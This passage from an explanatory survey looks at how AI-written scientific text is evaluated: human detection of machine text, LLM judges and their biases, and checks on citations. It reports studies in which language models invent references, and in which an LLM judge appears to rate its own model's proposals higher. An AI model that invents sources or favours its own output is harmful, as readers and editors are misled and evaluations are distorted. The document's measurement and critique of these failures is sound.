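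Experience with language models seems to help people recognise machine-written text more than training does. According to research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, but people who use language models for writing every day recognised machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Blinding raters may therefore become harder as more scientists use these models daily.

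Two recent studies of scientific text found much higher recognition rates. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected 32 one-page research proposals, one by a human and three by AI models for each of eight projects. All followed the same template, and ChatGPT had corrected the spelling and grammar of the human ones. Four senior physicists still correctly identified 79% of the machine proposals and 72% of the human ones. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

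The reviewers suspected a machine when a proposal looked too clean, had a tidy five-step plan, used round numbers in its timeline, or cited nothing. They took as signs of a human author citations by author and year, insider jargon such as "blobs", and the word "we". Correcting the grammar leaves most of these cues in place. However, the reviewers often disagreed about whether a particular feature suggested a human or a machine.

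On average, the reviewers rated the human and machine proposals almost equally, at 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. But they guessed the author of each proposal before scoring it, so their guesses could have influenced the scores. The human proposal scored higher in five of the eight projects, but a few weak human proposals, including one that scored 2.4, pulled the human average down.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the machine's lead over it. Part of this correlation arises because the lead is the machine's score minus the human's, so a low human score produces a large lead even if the machine's proposals are equally good in every project. The result still supports their warning that such comparisons depend on how much effort the human writers make.

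Some cues that a model wrote a text are in the structure of its argument rather than its style. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) gave four language models the content and cited works of 76 linguistics papers and had them write introductions of the same length as the originals. An introduction usually describes the field, points out a gap in it and presents the new study. The human authors skipped at least one of these parts in 28% of their introductions, while the models almost always included all three. About a third of the human introductions opened with a review of earlier work, compared with at most 12% for any model.

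The researchers then briefed a student from outside the project on these patterns. The student read 120 introductions, half written by humans and half by Claude Opus 4.8, and sorted 108 correctly. The student cited the structure of the argument as a reason in 118 cases and the writing style in only 15. This was one reader who knew what to look for, so ordinary raters would probably do worse. Still, rewording the sentences would not have hidden the author from this reader.

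Evaluators can measure how well the blinding worked by asking raters, after they score each text, whether a human or a model wrote it. They can then compare the scores of texts that raters took for human with those of texts they took for machine-written. A difference doesn't prove bias, because raters may assume that good texts are human. It would be stronger evidence of bias if raters gave lower scores to machine texts they recognised than to equally good ones they didn't, but testing this requires an independent measure of quality.

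### What more raters, more time and narrower questions repair

More raters reduce the influence of individual taste and strictness. If the scores of two single raters correlate at $\rho$, the average scores of two panels with $k$ raters each should correlate at

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If $\rho$ is 0.3, two panels of three raters would correlate at 0.56 and two panels of nine at 0.79. For comparing two systems, the extra ratings are often more useful on new questions, because this also averages out differences between questions. Neither approach removes a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for fluent prose.

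More time lets raters check what they read. With an hour per answer, an expert could have searched for the papers that GPT-4o cited and found that many did not exist. But time helps less with matters of judgement. The scientists who rated peer reviews spent an average of over four hours on each paper and still often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Here the evaluator needs raters who know the subject better, or a discussion between those who disagree.

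Narrower questions separate qualities that a single preference mixes, such as the correctness and significance of a criticism. They also direct raters' attention to facts they might otherwise skip. But raters who judge criticisms one at a time can't mark a review down for overlooking a fatal flaw, because there is no criticism to rate. The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the answers. Kim and colleagues counted only criticisms that met all three conditions, which treats a false criticism the same as a true but minor one. An editor who considers false criticisms much worse could prefer the best human reviewer to GPT-5.2 based on the same ratings.

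## Language models as judges

Few evaluators can pay specialists to spend hours on every text, so many prompt a language model to rate the texts instead. The practice has spread from benchmarks to peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

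### One judgement, step by step

An LLM judge receives a prompt and a text, and returns a verdict, usually with a written reason. D'Souza and colleagues list the parts of such a prompt for judging short answers to scientific questions. In one example, the answer summarises the abstracts of several papers to address a question about recent advances in X-ray lasers. The prompt explains what such a summary should do, assigns the model the role of evaluator, states one criterion, such as correctness, and describes what deserves each mark from 1 to 5. It also requires the model to keep to the source material and to give the mark and a reason in a fixed, machine-readable format. The judge receives the question and the abstracts along with the answer, and judges each of nine criteria in a separate run.

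"Correctness" here means that the answer represents the abstracts correctly, so the mark measures grounding, not accuracy.

Judging a whole paper takes a longer prompt. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) bases its prompt on the steps that ICLR 2026 recommends to its reviewers. The model has to identify the paper's question, check whether the paper supports its claims, list strong and weak points, and give a rating on a scale where 8 means "accept, good paper". One step is to look up related work, which a model can do only with a search tool.

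Some evaluators also give the judge material to compare the text with, such as a reference text or a set of papers. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes research ideas in AI, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged. For most criteria, software first retrieved papers related to each idea. The researchers fixed this selection before scoring so that both judges used the same papers.

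The last step is to combine the verdicts. Liu and colleagues averaged the marks within each of 38 research domains and then across domains, so every domain counted equally. They reported the two judges separately, which matters because the same set of ideas received an average mark for importance of 4.18 out of 5 from Astra and 3.26 from Opus. A mark of 4 from an LLM judge therefore means little unless we know which model gave it.

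### Marks, choices and checklists

A judge can mark each text alone, choose between two texts, or check a text against separate rubric items. Marking needs the fewest judgements, only 40 for 40 reports, but a judge may give many texts the same mark. Choosing forces the judge to distinguish between texts, and on revised paragraphs it matched researchers' preferences better than marking did. But comparing every pair of 40 reports, in both orders, takes 1,560 judgements. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared research reports from an automated pipeline and reduced the number of judgements to 224 with a six-round schedule borrowed from chess tournaments.

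Rubrics split one large judgement into many small ones, which current models make well. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 rubric items. For 1,615 of these, the judge decided whether a long research report met a single requirement. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently, agreed on 90% (kappa 0.81), and settled the rest by rechecking the text.

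The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success on met and unmet requirements, so a judge that marks every requirement as met scores 50%. On the research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. Most models scored lower on logic and facts than on format. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95% on format but 86% on logic.

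Peng and colleagues removed items that were ambiguous, called for a subjective preference or depended on missing information, so these results apply to well-written rubrics. Even then, an error rate of 5% means about one wrong verdict in a 20-item report. Checking several items in one prompt saves money but lowers accuracy.

Judges do much worse when they assess long documents as a whole. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared judges with experts on texts that averaged about 9,000 tokens. The table shows how often three judges ranked a pair of texts in the same order as the experts. Each judge worked without extra guidance, then with a rubric, then with reference material such as an expert's report.

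| Judge | Guidance | Research reports | Surveys: structure | Surveys: content | Systematic reviews: insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 47% | 42% | 33% | 41% |
| | Rubric | 71% | 72% | 20% | 39% |
| | Reference | 56% | 31% | 23% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 59% | 71% | 78% | 46% |
| | Rubric | 72% | 63% | 61% | 39% |
| | Reference | 68% | 80% | 74% | 48% |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 60% | 69% | 75% | 51% |
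| | Rubric | 71% | 73% | 65% | 48% |
| | Reference | 69% | 81% | 62% | 44% |

A rubric made all three judges more accurate on research reports but less accurate on the content of surveys. Reference material brought two of them to about 80% on survey structure but made GPT-5.2 worse. No judge scored much above 50% on the systematic reviews. A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge usually chose the worse text, because a tie also counts as an error if the experts had a preference. These models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, no form of guidance helped on every task, so an evaluator can't assume that adding a rubric makes a judge more accurate.

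The gap between the two benchmarks makes sense because the judge can check a single item by looking for it in the text, while comparing two surveys requires weighing many strengths and weaknesses against each other. With a checklist, whoever writes the rubric does that weighing by setting the weights.

### How researchers validate a judge

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people, but the result depends heavily on what they ask those people to do.

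Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, built a system that searches the web and writes long reports, and used an LLM judge to score it. To check the judge, they showed five annotators its score and reasoning for each of 254 rubric criteria across ten reports. The annotators rated 97.5% "reasonable" rather than "unreasonable", and all five approved 88.6% of the scores.

This shows that the judge rarely gave an indefensible score, which is much weaker than showing that it gave the right one. An annotator who would have given a 6 might accept either a 5 or a 7 as reasonable, especially after reading a fluent argument for it. Differences within that range can decide a ranking. On the same benchmark, the best version of Shi and colleagues' system scored 53.08 and its closest competitor scored 52.54.

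The annotators' agreement is also weaker than the reported figure suggests. Shi and colleagues report 0.95, but they use Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. The annotators raised 32 objections across 29 criteria, so they almost never objected to the same score. Kappa calculated from these counts is below 0.1, so the exercise was of little use for identifying which scores were wrong.

Artiles and colleagues checked GPT-5.5's judgements against those of 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of research reports without seeing the model's verdict, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts who judged the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time.

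A judge can do this without knowing more than the experts. Suppose each expert picks the report that most experts would favour with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.58 when $q$ is 0.7. Even a judge that always returned the majority verdict would therefore match a single expert only about 70% of the time. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to that ceiling. Two experts agree less often because both of their verdicts contain individual noise.

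With only ten pairs, however, the 68% has a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 80%. The judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 18. The study is a far better test than asking people to approve the judge's scores, but its result is still quite uncertain.

We therefore can't tell from the two figures, 97.5% and 68%, which judge is better. If Artiles and colleagues had asked their participants whether GPT-5.5's verdicts were reasonable, the participants would probably have approved most of them, including many they would not have reached on their own.

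Liu and colleagues measured how well language models' scores correlated with those of human experts. Three experts scored 72 research ideas on six criteria, without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker models had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Soundness, which asks whether an idea's core argument holds, was the hardest criterion for both the experts and the models to judge. It was also the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

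Astra's 0.59 can be compared directly with 0.57 only if both are correlations with single experts. If 0.59 is Astra's correlation with the average of the three experts, it should be compared with the expected correlation between a fourth expert and that average, which is about 0.67. Astra would then do somewhat worse than a human rater.

Researchers can also validate a judge without human ratings by damaging a text on purpose. D'Souza and colleagues made subtle changes, such as swapping the last two sentences, and extreme ones, such as adding sports news to an answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific. The smallest of their four judges, Llama 3.1 8B, still rated answers with sports news above 4 out of 5 for correctness.

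D'Souza and colleagues then trained this judge on examples of good and bad marking. Training only on undamaged answers made it more lenient, and adding only damaged ones made it too harsh. After training on a mixture, it gave about 1 to the extreme cases and about 3 to the subtle ones, as the researchers intended, though an otherwise correct answer with one stray sentence arguably deserves more than a 1. The test also used the same recipes for damaging answers as the training did, so the judge may have learned to spot the recipes. One advantage of planted errors over expert opinion is that everyone knows the damaged text is worse.

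### Order, length and model-written prose

When a judge compares two texts, their order can influence its choice. Chen and colleagues therefore present every pair in both orders and average the results. Artiles and colleagues also used both orders. Suppose a judge decides 60 of 100 pairs on their merits and picks whichever text comes first in the other 40. If each pair is shown in only one order, the evaluator sees 100 confident verdicts. Showing the pairs in the opposite order as well reverses those 40 verdicts, so the evaluator can treat the pairs as ties but still doesn't learn which text the judge would prefer on merit.

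Length and detail are harder to deal with, because a longer text may really be better. Liu and colleagues produced two versions of each idea, a short card and a longer research plan with the same problem, claim and mechanism. For ideas from their single-agent system, Astra's average mark for soundness rose from 3.58 for the cards to 4.12 for the plans, and Opus's rose from 3.47 to 3.80. Marks for contribution hardly changed, and those for importance fell slightly.

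The effect is large enough to change how the systems rank. By Astra's marks, the short cards came eighth among eleven systems for soundness, while the longer plans would have come first. Liu and colleagues conclude that marks for soundness and overall quality depend mainly on how detailed the description is. The increase may not all be bias, because the plans also drew on further literature searches and a fuller argument may be sounder. But evaluators comparing ideas should make sure that the write-ups are equally detailed.

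A judge may also prefer text written by its own model or by language models in general. D'Souza and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own answers. All four judges, including Qwen 2.5 itself, preferred Qwen 2.5's answers, so the result can't rule out self-preference in Qwen's case. The models were also much weaker than today's.

The *InsightPro* scores are more concerning. On a 100-point scale for proposal quality, averaged over the eleven systems, Astra rated proposals written with Astra about 12 points above those written with GLM-5.3-Flash, while Opus rated them about 6 points above. A generally wider spread in Astra's scores doesn't explain this, because Astra separated GLM's proposals from Qwen3.8-27B's by about 1 point, compared with 2 for Opus. The pattern could come from self-preference or from real strengths in Astra's proposals that Opus underrates. The expert scores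 can't settle the question because all 72 ideas the experts scored came from Astra.

Artiles and colleagues had a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, write up the ideas from every method they compared, which limited how much differences in prose style could favour one method. This isn't an option for comparisons with a human baseline, because replacing the human wording would remove part of what the evaluator wants to judge.

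### Repeatability

A language model acting as a judge can give the same text different scores from one run to the next. Researchers at the University of Auckland measured this with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers, in a study published on October 14, 2026. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. The article's title misstates this figure, which is the share of papers whose scores did not drift.

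Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If every run gave a paper its usual score with the same probability $p$, all ten would give that score with probability $p^{10}$. This equals 0.565 when $p$ is about 0.94, so a single review would give the usual score about 94% of the time. In practice, scores probably vary mostly for papers close to the boundary between two scores, where one point is also most likely to matter.

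Comparing two scores requires knowing how much scores vary by chance. *Style over Substance?* (2026) collects ten independent reviews of each of ten papers from every AI reviewer it tests, then compares the spread of those scores with the score differences between versions of a paper. Such differences may not reflect the science, because rewording a paper without adding content can raise AI reviewers' scores, according to *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*.

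Evaluators can also repeat a judgement and combine the results. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote made rubric checks more reliable, though each extra vote helped less than the one before. As with human raters, combining judgements doesn't remove a preference that appears in every run.

### What agreement with experts can justify

The case for using LLM judges at scale is partly practical. Artiles and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons that require advanced training, and they argue that having experts make that many was not feasible. If a model agrees with an expert as well as a second expert would, the second expert seems unnecessary.

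King and Worthington conclude that AI reviews are now better, by every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They also cite two recent comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. All of these findings concern how useful the reviews are to authors and editors, and a review that makes excellent points can still give the paper the wrong score.

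A language model used as a judge may share preferences with the model that wrote the text, and these may not show up in the judge's agreement with experts. If a judge adds half a point to everything a language model wrote, every score in a sample of only machine texts rises by the same amount. The correlation with experts doesn't change, and neither do pairwise choices between machine texts. The bonus becomes visible only when the judge compares machine texts with human ones.

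Both studies that found human-level agreement used samples of this kind. The 72 ideas in *InsightPro* came from one model, and the reports that Artiles and colleagues tested came from an automated pipeline. The results support using these judges to compare similar machine texts, which is what both studies needed, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a judge would be fair to a human baseline.

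Shared errors also limit the benefit of using several models as judges. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers and missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers.

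A simple model shows how correlation weakens a panel. If $k$ reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at $r$, their average is as good as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent reviewers. For eight models to be worth 2.4 to 3.0 independent reviewers, $r$ has to be between 0.24 and 0.33. However many models joined, the panel could then never be worth more than $1/r$ reviewers, which is between three and a little over four. Human errors are correlated too, so the real calculation is more complicated, but the limit on larger panels remains.

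Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Letting the models discuss the papers didn't help, because they changed their scores together and kept their shared errors. *Position* reports a similar problem in AI reviews for ICLR 2026, which agreed too much within and across papers.

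Both sides are therefore right about different uses. A developer comparing two versions of the same system can reasonably rely on one well-tested judge if the outputs are similar in length and detail. A conference that replaced three human reviewers with three models would lose much of the benefit of having three opinions, even if each model agreed with humans as well as another human would. Anyone comparing machine texts with human ones needs expert scores for both, because only these can reveal whether a model judge favors machine prose.

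Experts need to score only a random sample of the machine texts and of the human texts. Suppose a judge gives machine texts an average of 4.2 and human texts an average of 3.8. On the sampled texts, the judge's scores average 0.5 points higher than the experts' for machine texts and 0.1 points higher for human texts. The corrected difference is $(4.2 - 3.8) - (0.5 - 0.1) = 0$, so the machine texts no longer score higher than the human ones.

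The correction also has a margin of error. If the gap between the judge's and the expert's scores varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, samples of 50 machine-written and 50 human-written texts give a margin of about 0.3 points either way. Halving that margin requires four times as many expert ratings.

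## Checking claims and citations

Experts and LLM judges often assess a text without opening the papers it cites, so a well-written answer with bad references can get high marks from both. A citation check compares the text with its sources. If a literature review cites a trial for the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults, an evaluator can ask whether the trial exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the review leaves out contrary evidence.

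These questions can have different answers. The cited trial may be real but have tested another drug. It may support the sentence, but larger trials may have since contradicted its result. A review can describe three trials correctly and still mislead readers by omitting seven that found no benefit. "Citation accuracy" therefore means little unless evaluators say which of these questions they checked. *MuninAI* (2026) describes CiteTracer, a framework that checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

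### Splitting a text into claims

A sentence can make several claims. Suppose a review contains the sentence, "In a trial of 4,000 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by a tenth and caused no serious side effects." The cited paper confirms the number of participants and the fall in blood pressure, but reports two cases of kidney failure caused by the drug. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence must mark the whole sentence unsupported. A claim-by-claim check finds two supported claims and one contradicted claim, so the author knows what to correct.

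To make such a check, a person or a language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with the name of the drug. The checker then removes claims that need no source, such as a remark about how the review is organised. For every other claim, the checker finds the relevant passage in the cited paper and judges whether it supports the claim. For this step, Asai and colleagues used a model that labels claims in OpenScholar's answers as supported, contradicted or not settled by the source.

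Splitting a sentence into separate claims can introduce errors. For example, a checker might take "The drug lowered blood pressure, but only in patients who also took a diuretic" and test "the drug lowered blood pressure" on its own, which is a broader claim than the author made.

The percentage of supported claims also depends on what counts as a claim. If a text makes 18 correct statements about sample sizes and dates and gets both of its main findings wrong, 90% of its claims are supported. An evaluator who cares mostly about findings should score them separately or give them more weight.

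### Citation recall, precision and F1

Citation recall is a share of statements, and citation precision is a share of citations. Suppose a text has ten statements that need a source and twelve citations. The citations support eight of the statements, and nine of the twelve citations support the statement they are attached to. Then

$$R = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80, \qquad P = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.80}{0.75 + 0.80} \approx 0.77$$

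F1 is calculated the same way as for ROUGE, so a text again needs both high precision and high recall to score well. If an author gives a perfect citation for one of ten statements and none for the other nine, precision is 1 but recall is 0.1, and F1 is only 0.18. An author who cites six papers for every sentence may get high recall, but precision will be low if most of those papers are irrelevant.

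Evaluators also have to decide whether to score invented references. Go and colleagues report citation F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.73 for LiRA's literature reviews on two datasets, but they removed invented titles before scoring. In the example above, suppose two of the three bad citations were to papers that don't exist. Removing them raises precision to 9/10 and F1 to 0.85 and leaves recall at 0.80, although the system is no better. Removing invented references is reasonable if a real product would filter them out too. Otherwise, the evaluator should report how many there were.

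### OpenScholar's citation scores

Asai and colleagues calculated citation scores for the 108 questions that scientists had also answered. The F1 values below are calculated from the precision and recall they report. PaperQA2 is a rival system that also searches the literature.

| Author of the answers | Average words | Papers cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43% |
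| OpenScholar, small model | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5% | 43.2% | 43% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0% | 37.1% | 38% |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1% | 42.2% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without search | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1% |

According to the preprint's abstract, OpenScholar's citation accuracy is "on par with human experts". This is true of the small model, but the GPT-4o version scored slightly below the human writers, even though the experts clearly preferred its answers to the human-written ones. PaperQA2 had the highest citation F1 but wrote short answers that cited about three papers each, so a good citation score doesn't mean that an answer covers the literature.

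All of these percentages are probably too low, because the software ignores citations in neighbouring sentences. Suppose a scientist describes a trial in three sentences and cites it only after the last one. A reader would take the citation to cover all three, but the software counts the first two as unsupported, so recall is 0.33. If the scientist repeated the citation after every sentence, recall would be 1.

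The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often scientists cite the wrong paper. They are more useful for comparing systems, but only if the systems place their citations in similar ways. A system that puts a citation after nearly every sentence has an advantage over a person who writes in the usual academic style.

The software also compared each sentence from systems that search with the passages they had retrieved, but for models without search it used the abstracts of whichever cited papers existed. GPT-4o could therefore lose points for correctly citing a detail that appears only in the body of a paper. But this can't explain a score near zero, because most of the papers it cited didn't exist.

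OpenScholar also checks its own citations before it returns an answer. When Asai and colleagues removed this step from the GPT-4o version, citation F1 on the computer science questions fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. When they instead removed the step that puts the most relevant passages first, it fell to 22.9%. At least in this system, having good passages to cite mattered more than checking the citations afterwards.

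### How often models invent references

The OpenScholar preprint reports in its abstract that GPT-4o without search invented 78% to 90% of its citations, but elsewhere it gives a rate of 95% for biomedicine. Newer models invent fewer citations but still invent many without a search tool.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers. They asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the missing reference without web search. Software searched four databases for each title the models gave, and the researchers reviewed every possible match by hand.

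Across all 26 models, 55% of the responses were references to papers that don't appear in any of the databases. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35%, and only 32% of their responses were correct in every detail. Among individual models, the share of responses that referred to papers missing from the databases ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

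Claude Opus 4.8's rate of invented references was low partly because it declined to give a reference in 52% of cases. Of the references it did give, 21% were invented, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining is much better than inventing a paper, but a model that always declined would have a rate of zero and be useless for finding references. Evaluators should therefore report both the share of requests a model declines and the share of its references that are invented.

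The test was also harder than an ordinary request. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself an invented one that had been published. Some of these passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would raise the rate of invented references.

Many references cited real papers but got details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of cases. Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of these and Sonnet in 29%. In the incorrect lists, the models typically got the first author right and made up the others. This error is less serious than an invented paper because a reader can still find the paper by its title. However, a checker that requires every detail to match will reject both.

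*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports rates of invented references from 11% to 57% for ten models without search. These rates are probably too high, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references classified as invented, 8 turned out to be real. Naser instead takes this result as a sign that the rates are conservative. The rates also seem to count uncertain matches as inventions, although 71 of 75 such matches were genuine.

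How often a model invents references also depends on what it is asked for. All ten models invented more references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" papers than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser also describes an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. A rate measured on famous papers in a large field is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would invent references when asked for recent papers in a small field.

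### What search tools change

A model that can search the web may still cite an address that doesn't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited. If an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages. They took an archived copy to mean that the page had once existed, and classified the address as invented if there was none.

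By this test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, though some may be real pages that the archive never saved. The ten systems are also fairly old, with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent web addresses more often than models that make a single search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and the higher rate mostly reflects one of them. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems.

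Giving models a tool to test their own links cut the share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify about a fifth of the links from these two models, often because the sites blocked automated visits. Even if a link works, the page may have nothing to do with the claim.

In a companion to their study of physics proposals, Liu and colleagues checked 641 references supplied by models from mid-2025. Only 3% were invented, but 64% had at least one wrong detail. None of the references from ChatGPT Deep Research were invented, and 78% were correct in every detail. For current systems with good search tools, confirming that a source exists is becoming the easier part of checking a citation.

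### Invented references in published papers

Authors who use these models may catch invented references before they publish, so researchers have audited millions of published papers to find out how many get through. Maxim Topaz led one audit, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported it the same day.

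The audit covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Software looked up the identifier attached to each reference and checked whether the paper it led to matched the reference's title and other details. If it didn't, the software searched for the title in four databases. It classified a reference as invented if the title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the paper was real but the identifier was wrong.

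The software checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the number of invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. By then, one paper in 277 (about 36 in 10,000) had at least one invented reference. The 56.9 figure is higher because some papers had several.

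At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

### Why false alarms matter

CIDRAP also reports that the audit's software had a precision of 91%, which means that about 91 of every 100 references it classified as invented were invented. It does not mean that the software classified 91% of all references correctly. If it had wrongly flagged 9% of the real references, it would have raised 8.7 million false alarms. Even a rate of 0.1% would have produced 97,000, far more than the number of invented references.

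In general, if a share $\pi$ of references is invented and a checker flags a share $s$ of the invented references and a share $f$ of the real ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

When invented references are rare, $f$ has to be tiny. If the 91% applies to the audit's final count, about 360 of the 4,046 references are false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked. The researchers needed a series of filters to reach that rate.

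Checkers available to editors are much less precise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 problematic references, more than any other tool, but also flagged 36 real ones.

In that test, 47% of RefChecker's warnings were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 3 in 1,000 references were invented, just 0.6% of its warnings would be correct. An editor would have to look up about 175 flagged references to find one that was invented. Three documents are too few for a reliable estimate, and the tools made many of their errors by misreading references in PDF files. Still, the calculation shows why editors should check a flagged reference by hand before concluding that it was invented.

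*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, treated references that matched no database record as only possibly invented, because a database may lack the paper or the software may have misread the title. It classified a reference as invented only after repeated manual searches had failed and the reference was found to contain verifiably false details.

### Estimating inventions without identifying them

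Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid false alarms differently. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. After several rounds of matching and cleaning, 1.54% still had no match, which would be about 1.7 million. Many of these were real, so the researchers also searched for them in Google Scholar, then compared the share still unmatched with its level before language models came into wide use. They attribute the increase to invented references.

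Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% have none now. In a million new references, an estimated $1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.013 - 0.010) = 3{,}000$ are then invented. The method doesn't show which of the 13,000 unmatched references these are.

By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025. This figure assumes the trend continued after August, when their data end.

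The estimate also assumes that the old error rate would have stayed the same. The reported rates and counts imply that the four collections added about 4 million references in August 2025, of which nearly 13,000 were invented, by this method's estimate. If the share of real references without a match had risen by just 0.1 percentage points, for example because authors cited more reports that the databases don't list, that would account for about 4,000 of the 13,000. But the researchers accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so they miss invented references that other authors have copied.

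The two audits give very different figures for the same kind of literature. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means almost 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* letter gives 51.3 per 10,000 for the last quarter of 2025, less than a twentieth of that.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each audit can detect. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The researchers also measured precision but not recall, so the number of fabricated references they missed is unknown. The *Lancet* count is better evidence about particular references,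 but the estimate by Zhao and colleagues may be closer to the total. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024.

### Why the counts don't prove that a model wrote them

Neither audit can show who or what invented a particular reference. The *Lancet* letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. For example, one pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 invented references in total. A rise in paper-mill activity or a change in the journals the database includes could explain part of the trend.

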